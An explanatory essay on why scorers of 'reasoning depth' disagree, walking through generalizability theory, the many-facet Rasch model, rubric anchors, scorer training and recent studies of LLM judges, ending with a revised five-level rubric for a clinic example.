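A low reliability coefficient shows that scorers disagree, but not whether the cause is differences in severity, differences in interpretation or random error. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Suppose Ruth scores four answers for depth, and three other people each score them twice.

| Answer | Ruth | Severe scorer | Scorer who looks for rival causes | Erratic scorer |
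|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, no rival causes | 4 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 5 |
| B: long, no rival causes | 3 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 4 |
| C: short, several rival causes | 3 | 2, then 2 | 4, then 4 | 4, then 2 |
| D: short, several rival causes | 2 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 |

In the first round, all three scorers differ from Ruth by one level on every answer, so their percent agreement with her is zero. Correlation identifies the severe scorer, whose scores rise and fall exactly with Ruth's, but it is zero for both of the others, who gave identical scores. Only the second round shows that just one of those two has a settled view of depth.

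High agreement can be just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show how severe the raters are. Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) analyses essays from a German language exam, which 18 trained raters marked on a four-level scale. Two pairs of raters had the same weighted kappa, 0.67, but one pair was the two most severe of the 18 raters and the other included the most lenient. After adjustment for the essays each rater had marked, the severe pair's marks were about a level lower than the other pair's, so an examinee's result could depend on which pair marked the essay.

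### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, replaces the single error term of classical theory with several, one for each source a study can separate. In the simplest design, every scorer scores every response once, and each score is a sum of four parts:

$$X_{rs} = \mu + \nu_r + \nu_s + \nu_{rs,e}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $\nu_r$ is how far response $r$ lies above or below that average, and $\nu_s$ reflects how lenient or severe scorer $s$ is. The last term is the remainder, which mixes random error with the response-by-scorer interaction, a scorer's tendency to score a particular response higher or lower than its general quality and the scorer's severity would predict. Interpretive variation belongs in the interaction, since Omar gives extra credit only to answers that weigh rival causes.

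A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from differences among responses, from differences in scorers' severity, and from everything else. Suppose Ruth, Omar and two colleagues score 100 responses. The analyst subtracts each response's average and each scorer's average from the scores, and finds that the remaining variance, $\sigma^2_{rs,e}$, is 0.40. The responses' averages have a variance of 0.60. Each is an average over four scorers, so 0.40/4 = 0.10 of that comes from the remaining variance, and the variance among responses, $\sigma^2_r$, is 0.50. The scorers' averages have a variance of 0.104. Each is an average over 100 responses, so 0.40/100 = 0.004 of that comes from the remaining variance, and the variance in severity, $\sigma^2_s$, is 0.10.

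The analyst can use these components to calculate the reliability of an average over $n$ scorers. In this simple design, relative reliability (the generalizability coefficient) equals the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, and absolute reliability (the dependability coefficient) equals the agreement version, which counts differences in scorers' severity as error.

$$\text{relative} = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{rs,e}/n} \qquad \text{absolute} = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_s/n + \sigma^2_{rs,e}/n}$$

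For one scorer:

$$\text{relative} = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.40} = 0.56 \qquad \text{absolute} = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.10 + 0.40} = 0.50$$

For the average of four:

$$\text{relative} = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.10} = 0.83 \qquad \text{absolute} = \frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.025 + 0.10} = 0.80$$

The components also show how much correcting for severity could help. Severity accounts for only a fifth of the variance that isn't due to the responses, so even a perfect correction would raise a single scorer's absolute reliability only from 0.50 to 0.56.

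### Why scorers have to score the same answers twice

The 0.40 still mixes scorers' settled views of particular answers with their momentary lapses. We can't separate the two when each scorer scores each response only once. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about AI benchmarks, where a single attempt can't show whether a model is unusually good at a question or made a lucky guess.

Having scorers score the same answers twice separates random error from the interaction, because scorers repeat a settled view but usually don't repeat a lapse. The average squared difference between a scorer's first and second scores for the same answer is twice the random variance, $\sigma^2_e$. If that average is 0.20, random error accounts for 0.10 of the 0.40 and the interaction, $\sigma^2_{rs}$, for 0.30. If it is 0.60, random error accounts for 0.30 and the interaction for 0.10.

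A team with one scorer and time for ten rounds would get very different results in the two cases. With $k$ rounds from one scorer, relative reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{rs} + \sigma^2_e/k}$$

When most of the remainder is random, ten rounds raise reliability from 0.56 to 0.79. When most of it is interaction, ten rounds raise reliability only to 0.62, and more rounds can't raise it above 0.63. In that case, the team would do better to hire a second scorer, which raises reliability to 0.71 whether the remainder is mostly random or mostly interaction.

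If the second round of scoring comes too soon, people who remember their first scores will repeat them, which makes random error look smaller than it is. The interaction can also include effects other than differences in interpretation. For example, Omar might mark the clinic answer down every time because he dislikes text reminders. To show that interpretation is responsible, a team needs evidence of a pattern, such as Omar scoring above Ruth whenever an answer weighs rival causes. The team could also compare the size of the interaction across dimensions. If the same people scoring the same answers produce a large interaction for depth and almost none for correctness, a dislike of text reminders is a poor explanation.

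Finding where disagreement comes from requires more than one scorer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers the common case of one model judge working from one set of instructions. If the judge repeats a mistake across one response's criteria, or on one criterion across responses, the mistake looks like a real property of that response or criterion. No statistic computed from those scores can separate such mistakes from real properties.

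Adding scorers improves the estimates but can't settle which reading of depth is right. Suppose seven in ten of the people a team could hire read depth as Ruth does, and three in ten as Omar does. Ruth's camp gives the clinic answer a 4 and Omar's gives it a 2, so with enough scorers the average settles near 3.4. In a town with the proportions reversed, it settles near 2.6. Both averages would be almost perfectly reproducible, with a calculated reliability close to 1. The theory calls the long-run average the universe score, and its value depends on whom the team counts as an acceptable scorer.

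### Adding prompts, models and runs

When models are the judges, scores can also vary with the choice of model, the wording of the instructions, and from one run to the next. The theory calls these sources of variance facets. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) shows how to split the variance among them. The data are artificial, so the variance shares illustrate the method and aren't evidence about real models. Three simulated models score 120 learners' written requests to a professor for more time, using a scale from 0 to 5, five times each, under four wordings of the same rubric.

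Differences between responses account for 67.5% of the variance in the 7,200 scores. The largest source of error is the response-by-model interaction, at 9.5%, meaning the models differ in which responses they score higher. Run-to-run variation accounts for 6.7% and differences in severity between models for 4.8%.

A researcher who only reran one model with one set of instructions would have missed most of this. Across repeated runs, Krippendorff's alpha has a median of 0.93. But one model's particular view of a response comes back on every run, so a rerun test counts it as signal. In Kishore's figures, responses have a variance of 1.089, the three interactions between responses and judging conditions have 0.052, 0.154 and 0.072, and runs have 0.108. Whether the interactions count as signal or as error makes all the difference:

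$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.475} = 0.93 \qquad \frac{1.089}{1.475} = 0.74$$

The second figure is the relative reliability of one score when the researcher wants the result to hold for other models and wordings. A decision study, or D-study, uses the same components to predict how reliable scores from other designs would be.

| Prompts × models × runs | Scores per response | Relative | Absolute |
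|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Four scores spread over two prompts and two models are more reliable than five from rerunning one setup. The figures also depend on the claim being made. If the researcher only wants to know how these three models score, the target is their shared verdict, and the relative figure for the last design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The lower figure applies to claims about capable models in general, and even that is uncertain. The variance in severity among models is estimated at 0.077, but with only three models, its 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136.

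Kishore also built a flaw into the data by making the models reward length. Relative to simulated human scores, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length (about ten words). Because all three models shared this bias, it added to the variance among responses and so made the scores look more reliable. The average from the last design in the table still correlated at 0.88 with the human scores. The flaw showed up only when Kishore tested whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length, and someone would have to suspect length already to run that test.

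### The many-facet Rasch model

A G-study can show that severity varies across a group of scorers, but it doesn't correct the score of an answer that a strict scorer marked. Many testing organisations make that correction with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's work.

The model predicts the odds that a response will get a given level rather than the one below it:

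$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_r - \delta_d - \alpha_s - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_r$ is the response's quality, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$, $\alpha_s$ is the scorer's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from level $k-1$ to level $k$. All four are in logits, the natural logarithm of odds. Suppose a response has quality 1, depth has difficulty 0, and the step from 3 to 4 has difficulty 0.5. If Ruth's severity is −0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so she is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. If Omar's severity is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, so he is equally likely to give either.

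A computer estimates all the values together from the scores. It can then calculate a "fair average", the score a response would be expected to get from a scorer of average severity. In the German exam, one examinee who had strict raters received marks averaging 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

The method needs shared responses that link all the scorers but, unlike the simplest G-study, doesn't need every scorer to score every response. Two raters marked each German essay, and one rater linked the whole group by also marking two of the essays assigned to each of the other 17 raters.

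*Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that training doesn't easily alter judges' perceptions, so correcting scores for severity afterwards is fairer and more manageable. In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, Linacre describes raters as independent experts rather than "scoring machines". On this view, a strict rater is not a problem as long as they are consistently strict.

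But $\alpha_s$ is a single number for each scorer, applied to every response. Ruth gives the clinic answer a 4 and a short reply with several rival causes a 2, while Omar does the reverse. Both scorers average 3, so the model estimates the same severity for both and makes no correction. It then places both answers in the middle, where neither scorer put them.

Some of the disagreement still shows up in the model's fit statistics, which compare a scorer's actual scores with the ones the model predicts. A value near 1 means the scores scatter about as much as predicted, and a higher value means they scatter more. If nine scorers share Ruth's reading, Omar's value will be high. An erratic scorer's value would be high too, so a high value doesn't identify the cause. If the scorers are evenly split, perhaps nobody will stand out, because each scorer's scatter is compared with the general level.

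Analysts can also add a term for the interaction between particular scorers and particular responses or dimensions. In the German exam, few pairings of rater and examinee gave unexpected results, but many pairings of rater and criterion did. Eckes had found elsewhere that trained, experienced raters fall into types, with some giving most weight to vocabulary and syntax and others giving more to correctness or fluency. A team can use these estimates to decide where to look for the source of a disagreement, but to correct scores with them, the team would have to decide whose reading is right.

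Researchers now apply the model to AI evaluation. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and model scorers of summaries, with a difficulty for each dimension. In such a design, a high difficulty for depth would mean that good depth scores are rare, but scorers could still agree perfectly. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) objects that a rater may be more severe with some people than with others, and describes newer versions that also let some raters be more consistent than others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) defends the stricter tradition, in which analysts treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality they are trying to measure, and don't adjust the model to remove it. The stricter approach has an advantage for a contested dimension like depth, because under a more flexible model, differences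 in how scorers interpret depth could be counted as inconsistency.

### Where model judges disagree

Three studies have estimated how much each source of disagreement contributes to the variance in real scores from model judges. None of them scored reasoning depth, so their percentages don't apply to it, but they show how much the main source depends on what the researchers wanted to measure.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared people with models directly. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails for an experimental version of a US exam, Advanced Placement Chinese. Two trained raters and seven models scored all 120 pieces from 0 to 6. The models ran from ChatGPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of them now well out of date. These are the variances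 for the overall scores, leaving out the average difficulty of the tasks:

| Source | Stories: people | Stories: models | Emails: people | Emails: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Scorer severity | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Task × scorer | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Student × scorer | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
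| Student × task × scorer, with random error | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

The models differed less than the people in average severity, but their scores were less reliable. With two tasks of each type and two scorers, relative reliability was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. The models were also less alike in severity on emails than their averages suggest, because the 0.188 for task × scorer means that a model could be lenient on one email task and strict on the other.

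Song and colleagues conclude that the models varied more than people in how they ranked students. That is true overall, but the steady part of that variation, student × scorer, was smaller for models than for people on the emails. The big difference is in the last row. The analysis had only one overall score from each scorer for each piece, so that row doesn't show whether the models took different views of particular essays or were erratic. Repeated runs would have distinguished the two.

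The same data show how easily a study can overstate reliability. The expected correlation between two people marking the same email is 0.85, but this figure treats a student's good or bad luck with that task as signal. Treating that luck as error lowers the correlation to 0.53. For the models, the same change lowers it from 0.65 to 0.29. The researchers also scored task completion, delivery and language use separately, and found only slightly higher reliability for task completion, which they considered the most objective of the three.

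Severity mattered much more in a study of AI safety scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI models judge whether 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark were safe. Messing varied the wording of the instructions and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and ran each combination repeatedly. Differences between judges in how often they said "safe" contributed 43.8% of the variance, disagreements about particular items 16.7%, and judges' different reactions to the wording 12.4%. Temperature had a negligible effect, as did wording by itself. When Messing left out any one judge, the three judge-related terms together still contributed between 68% and 83%.

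These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score, which makes random error look small. Random errors nearly cancel out in an average of thousands of judgments, whereas a judge's severity shifts all the scores in the same direction. Noise can be a much larger share of the variance in individual scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had two judges score the same responses 50 times, attributes 44.7% of that variance to noise. Messing's result therefore doesn't show that one run is enough to grade one answer.

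Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the safety average by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of repeats would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and cut the error by only another 5%. In a second test, on 4,676 comparisons between chatbots, Messing averaged model judges' 1-to-5 scores over three judges and five wordings, and agreement with human votes rose from 67.0% to 72.5%. Messing notes that none of the demonstrations tested ambiguous tasks requiring open-ended reasoning, where judges might disagree more about particular responses.

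Developers often want to compare AI systems rather than grade single answers, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures systems. Forty-two systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) answered questions from three public benchmarks. A similar group answered a fourth set of questions that Anand had picked to distinguish between systems. Nine judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

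If every judge is equally severe towards every system, severity cancels out of the comparison. A judge's particular liking for one system doesn't, and asking more questions won't reduce it, because the judge brings the same liking to every answer. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, relative reliability can rise only to

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{judge}}}$$

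On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine of Anand's judges, which included an outdated model, a deliberately weak one, and a second copy of another judge. With only the six current judges, which Anand takes as the main result, the ceiling rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench and was between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three question sets. One good judge may therefore be enough for some comparisons. To reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 MT-Bench questions, a team would need five current judges, or 25 if it drew them from the wider panel.

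The rubric also mattered. When Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The new version also used a ten-point scale and included reference answers for some questions, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of the three changes.

Anand nearly missed the random error. The service that ran the judges had stored their earlier replies and at first returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made every judge look perfectly consistent. A study with the same mistake would count all of its random error as settled disagreement.

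Anand also used news summaries rated by three experts to check whether greater reliability brought scores closer to expert opinion. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it didn't improve over the last four designs.

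## The case for clearer anchors and trained scorers

A team can correct the scores of a consistently strict scorer, but no correction will bring Ruth's and Omar's scores together once they have read "depth" in two different ways. People in one school of thought believe that most disagreement comes from vague wording and untrained scorers, and they would fix both before scoring starts. The rubric's author hadn't defined "some depth", so Ruth and Omar each had to come up with a sensible meaning. On this view, they would have agreed about the clinic answer if the author had spelled out what earns a 3 and checked that both could apply it. A low kappa is then a reason to rewrite the rubric and retrain the scorers, and careful work can remove most of the disagreement about depth.

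### From hospital wards to rubrics

The psychologists Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall developed the method for this approach in *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963). To make the anchors for rating hospital nurses unambiguous, they replaced adjectives with examples of what a nurse at each level could be expected to do. Head nurses wrote the examples, and other nurses sorted them, unlabelled, back into dimensions, which is the "retranslation" of the title. Smith and Kendall dropped an example if people couldn't agree on which dimension it illustrated or how good the behaviour was.

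A team could build anchors for the clinic rubric in the same way. Suppose it proposes "notes that missed appointments fall every spring" as an example of depth, but half the sorters file it under completeness. The team should discard that example because it doesn't separate the two dimensions. It should also discard "considers the evidence carefully" if all the sorters file it under depth but some rate it 3 and others 5.

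Behavioural anchors take a lot of work to write, and the results have been mixed. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors at two large hospitals rated 24 groups of nurses, using both Smith and Kendall's scale and a simpler one with numerical anchors. The supervisors agreed only slightly more, and were only slightly more confident in their ratings, with Smith and Kendall's scale. Kell, Martin‐Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, associate behavioural anchors in job interviews with higher reliability and less bias, but call them slow and expensive to construct. Hoffman (2012) notes that the results of the large literature on scale design have disappointed people. Part of the benefit may come from choosing the dimensions carefully, which a team could do without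 writing behavioural anchors.

Research on school and university rubrics is more encouraging. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007) and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they have separate dimensions, suit a particular topic, and come with sample answers or training, but that a rubric doesn't make judgements valid by itself. In *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010), Reddy and Andrade found that rubrics tend to help scorers interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and that clear, appropriate language is a central concern for validity. But many scorers in such studies received a rubric and training together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rubric's wording.

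### Training, testing and rechecking scorers

Training usually starts with a small group of experienced scorers. They score a batch of real answers separately, compare their scores, and pick answers that clearly illustrate each level. They then write a note explaining the score for each of these benchmark answers. New scorers study the benchmarks, score a practice set, and discuss every score that differs from the agreed one. For Ruth and Omar, a useful practice set would include a long answer that considers no rival causes, since they disagree about such answers.

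Benchmarks can help even without elaborate verbal anchors. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* reports that when scorers compared primary-school pupils' texts with benchmark texts, they differed less from one another, and their scores still converged with holistic and analytic scores. One set of benchmarks was equally reliable for several writing tasks, at least within a genre. This suggests that a team scoring AI output shouldn't expect benchmark answers about clinics to work for mathematical proofs.

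Trainees then take a qualifying test on answers they haven't seen. A team might require them to match the agreed score on at least 14 of 20 answers and never miss by more than one level. Each retake should use new answers. The team should also limit the number of attempts, because a scorer with a 30% chance of passing any one test has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three.

Scorers can drift after they qualify. To detect this, a scoring team can mix answers with agreed scores into the ordinary work without identifying them. If a scorer who was accurate at first now rates all of these answers half a level too high, she has become more lenient. If she rates long answers a level too high and short ones a level too low, her average could still be right. To catch this kind of change in how she interprets the rubric, the team has to compare her errors on different kinds of answers. A model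 judge needs the same check whenever its developer updates the model or someone edits its instructions.

Training has limits. All 18 raters of German essays in Eckes's analysis were trained, yet one pair marked about a level lower than another pair. Some studies of exam marking have found that training confused judges or made them less willing to use the full range of scores. Training may work better when scorers help write the rubric, as the nurses did with Smith and Kendall's anchors. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, which deals with essays by second-language writers, proposes a similar "bottom-up" approach to training that centres on the raters. But people who write a rubric together may agree for reasons that a newcomer couldn't find in its text.

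### New rules for scoring cognitive depth

*Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (Tseng, Akgun and Liu, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence that a rubric's wording affects scores for depth. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote "pretest" questions, which students try to answer before a lesson, for a university statistics course. It also scored the questions for cognitive depth, openness (how free students were to construct their own answers), relevance and clarity, with three levels for each. The levels of cognitive depth were recalling or understanding something, applying it, and analysing or evaluating it.

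Under the instructors' original rubric, the model matched the human score for depth on 70.5% of questions. Every mismatch was by one level, and the model scored too high about as often as too low, so correcting for severity would not have helped. Tseng and colleagues found three patterns in the mismatches. The model treated words such as "explain" and "why" as signs of analysis, even when a question only required students to understand a concept. It scored questions too high when they only asked students to outline a procedure. It also scored some short or yes/no questions too low, even though students would have had to judge an assumption to answer them.

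The researchers then rewrote the rubric, adding warnings about misleading surface features and specifying what counted as evidence for each level. They replaced broad cognitive terms with key characteristics, examples and a decision rule. They also drew an explicit boundary between neighbouring levels of depth, separating questions that ask students to interpret something from those that ask them to make and justify a decision.

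In a separate change, the researchers made the model reason about each dimension before it gave a score. They tested both rubrics with and without this step. The figures show how often the model and a human scorer chose the same level:

| | Original rubric, direct score | Original rubric, reasons first | New rubric, direct score | New rubric, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive depth | 70.5% | 87.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
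| Openness | 55.7% | 63.0% | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| Relevance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clarity | 98.4% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that explicit boundaries matter more than prompting the model to reason carefully. Once the rubric was clear, reasoning before scoring did not help the model rate depth. It still helped with openness, because the model had to list several plausible answers before it could judge how many there were.

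These are large gains, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. GPT-5.1 used the rubric to write the questions as well as to score them, so each version of the rubric produced a different set of questions. A model told that a deep question requires a decision and a justification will probably write deep questions that visibly require both. Some of the rise from 70.5% to 95.0% may therefore come from questions that were easier to classify. A cleaner test would apply both rubrics to the same questions.

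The comparison between direct and reasons-first scoring under the original rubric comes closer to that, because both conditions drew on the same pool. Agreement on depth still rose from 70.5% to 87.0%. But the reasons-first instructions for depth also sent the model through a "decision gate", where it had to classify the question's cognitive demand before choosing a level. That gate is close to an anchor itself, so this result may also favour clear rules over free reasoning. The remaining gap between 87.0% and 95.0% is about ten questions in 120, and chance could explain a good part of it.

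The near-perfect agreement on relevance and clarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the workflow had already removed every question that the model scored below the top level on either dimension. Nearly all the remaining questions were bound to get top marks from the model, so the humans only had to give top marks too. The workflow also removed questions when the model's paired comparisons contradicted its scores, which probably excluded some of the hardest cases for depth.

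Agreement between people improved much less. Two experienced statistics instructors scored 60 questions under each rubric, and Cohen's kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.78. With so few questions, that difference is well within sampling error. The kappas also cover the whole rubric, so they don't show whether the new rules helped the instructors agree about depth. The rules may have helped the model more than the instructors, since experienced teachers wouldn't take the word "explain" as proof of analysis.

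Finally, a short question is easier to score than a reasoning trace. Scorers can often tell from a question's wording whether students must make a decision, but they may have to follow a trace for several pages to see whether it really tests a rival explanation. The study shows that a model can learn two instructors' idea of depth from a page of rules, but not that the rules would work as well on model reasoning.

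### When the new wording is still vague

Longer anchors aren't always clearer. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) started with existing codebooks, the written instructions that human annotators had used. In one, annotators rated the complexity of short stories from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "very simple with no elaborate elements" and 3 meant "some complexity but lacks depth in certain areas". Two model judges used this codebook to score the same disjointed story. Anthropic's Claude treated it as disconnected fragments and gave it a 1, while DeepSeek's model treated the surreal, broken-up events as a source of complexity and gave it a 3.

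To improve the codebooks, the researchers tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the human ratings. They had a reasoning model rate each item 16 times and kept its reasoning from the first attempt that matched the human score. Another model then used the collected reasoning to write step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each level. With the new codebook, both judges gave the disjointed story a 2, matching the human rating.

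The gains across eight kinds of rating were modest. The average rank correlation between models and people rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with the better of two sets of rewrites, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) among four models rose from 0.580 to 0.621. The models agreed less than before about how engaging the stories were, with their ICC falling from 0.883 to 0.810. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old codebook may have encouraged a shared bias, making the earlier agreement superficial. That is possible, but if both a rise and a fall in agreement can count as improvement, agreement alone can't show whether a rewrite worked.

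Rewriting a scale can make models agree more with each other without bringing their rankings closer to people's. One rewrite of the complexity scale raised the ICC among the models from 0.613 to 0.771, the largest gain for any task, but their average rank correlation with human ratings of the stories fell slightly, from 0.428 to 0.401. The published example of the new complexity codebook still relies on phrases such as "lacks depth", and the researchers didn't test whether it helped human scorers. They had already removed items on which the original annotators differed widely, the ones clearer wording might have helped most.

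Tseng's new rules came from studying particular mistakes and specified how to handle those cases. The complexity rewrite mostly replaced short, vague descriptions with longer ones. That may be why it achieved less, although the studies differ in so many ways that comparing them directly is risky.

### Making the scorer show its evidence

A rubric can also require scorers to point to the words that justify a score. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues) used one model to extract the evidence relevant to a rubric from a student's answer and another to assign the score. For a science question, the first model recorded whether the student had reached a valid conclusion and listed each proposed improvement to the experiment. On four sets of student work, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scorers, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, by 0.016 to 0.093. But Meta's Llama-3.1-70B got worse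 on the science and biology questions, perhaps because extraction mistakes carried over into the scores.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, took the idea further. Their system first has a model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist, which then stays the same for every response. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and copies out supporting quotations, and a program checks that the quotations really appear in the text. The program then converts the marks into a score:

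$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(1 + (S-1)\mu\big)$$

where $S$ is the top of the scale and $\mu$ is the average mark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a depth checklist has four items, and the clinic answer earns a 2 for linking its steps and a 0 on three items about rival causes. Then $\mu$ is 0.25, and the score on a five-point scale is 2. If the judge can't supply enough valid quotations, the program caps the score, so an impression of depth can't earn a high mark on its own.

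On a set of argumentative essays, the full system with GPT-4o-mini reached a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.728 with human scorers, compared with 0.432 when the model scored the essays directly. But the system's last step adjusts the judge's scores to the human scale, using essays that people have already scored. When Hong and colleagues removed one part at a time, kappa fell to 0.699 without the fixed checklist, 0.690 without the check on quotations, and 0.264 without the adjustment to human scores.

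Most of the agreement therefore depended on calibration, which weakens the case for relying on wording alone. The system needs human scores to calibrate against, and someone must first decide whose scores to use. For a contested dimension, calibration would push the judge towards the interpretations of whoever scored the sample. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that locking a poor rubric preserves its faults, and that short quotations may miss qualities such as coherence across a long text. Short quotations could easily miss reasoning depth too.

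### Scales for scoring reasoning

Medical educators have worked on the wording of reasoning scales longer than AI researchers have. The IDEA tool, published in 2015, scores the reasoning in doctors' written notes in four areas: the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the reasoning, and the alternatives. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) report its ICCs as 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making, which they consider high enough for feedback but not for high-stakes decisions. In 2022, other researchers published a revised version, R-IDEA, which kept the four areas and reached an ICC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.90).

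Agreement was moderate before the rewrite and much better afterward, which seems to fit what the anchor school would predict. This evidence is only suggestive because the two sets of figures come from separate studies. Using a more varied set of notes, or reporting the reliability of a panel's average instead of a single scorer's, would raise an ICC even if the scale hadn't changed. Jiang and colleagues warn that the IDEA figures are specific to particular studies and don't set an upper limit on how reliably people can score reasoning.

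R-IDEA is also clearer because it measures only how well a doctor's note records the reasoning. It doesn't cover, for example, whether the written explanation led to the conclusion. Its anchors may distinguish well among trainee doctors' notes, but o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups. To compare newer models, a team would need anchors that distinguish among write-ups that now get full marks.

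*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* (2026) suggests how much a model judge can depend on its setup. In the study, GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. The researchers gave it a rubric, worked through sample answers with it, and checked its consistency through repeated scoring. Across three batches, its kappa with human scorers ranged from 0.731 to 0.754. When the researchers removed the context from the instructions and took away human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance.

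People who favour training can fairly cite GPT-4o's drop from near-human agreement to none. But the researchers removed context and human supervision at the same time, so the cause is unclear. If the lost context caused the drop, better instructions might fix it permanently. If the human supervisors had been catching and correcting mistakes, the earlier scores weren't the model's unaided work, and a team that switched to automatic scoring would lose that help. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer ones may perform better with bare instructions.

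### How many levels to define

Each level added to a rubric gives its writer another boundary to define. Most rubrics have three to five levels, according to the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), which means two to four boundaries. A ten-level scale has nine, and it is hard to imagine a useful description of the difference between a 6 and a 7 for depth.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models each score the same 150 items on three scales. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Agreement was lowest on the 0-to-10 scale, whereas it should have been lowest on 0 to 100 if extra levels were the problem. But scorers could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the effect of the numerical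 range more than the number of levels.

The best range also varied with the task. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale for open-ended chatbot answers (0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0 to 5) and on the 0-to-100 scale for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. The overall advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 was only 0.013, which is a poor reason to redesign a rubric. Agreement varied much more between tasks. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.582 for the quality of summaries. A five-point scale for depth is a reasonable choice because an author can describe five levels, but the author would still need to define depth.

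### New anchors for the clinic answer

The clinic rubric originally had the levels "superficial", "some depth" and "deep". To rewrite it, its author first has to decide what the manager needs. The manager wants to know whether the reminders caused the drop in missed appointments, so the author might define depth as how well an answer tests its conclusion against other possible causes.

| Score | What the answer does |
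|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a conclusion with no reason |
| 2 | Gives reasons but names no specific rival cause |
| 3 | Names a specific rival cause but doesn't test it |
| 4 | Tests a rival cause against a fact from the case, or says what record would test it |
| 5 | Tests at least two rival causes and says how certain the conclusion is as a result |

The scorer starts by copying out any sentence that names a rival cause. If there isn't one, the score can't go above 2. "Other factors may have contributed" doesn't count, because it names nothing the manager could check. The scorer ignores length, fluency and the number of steps. Factual mistakes affect only the correctness score.

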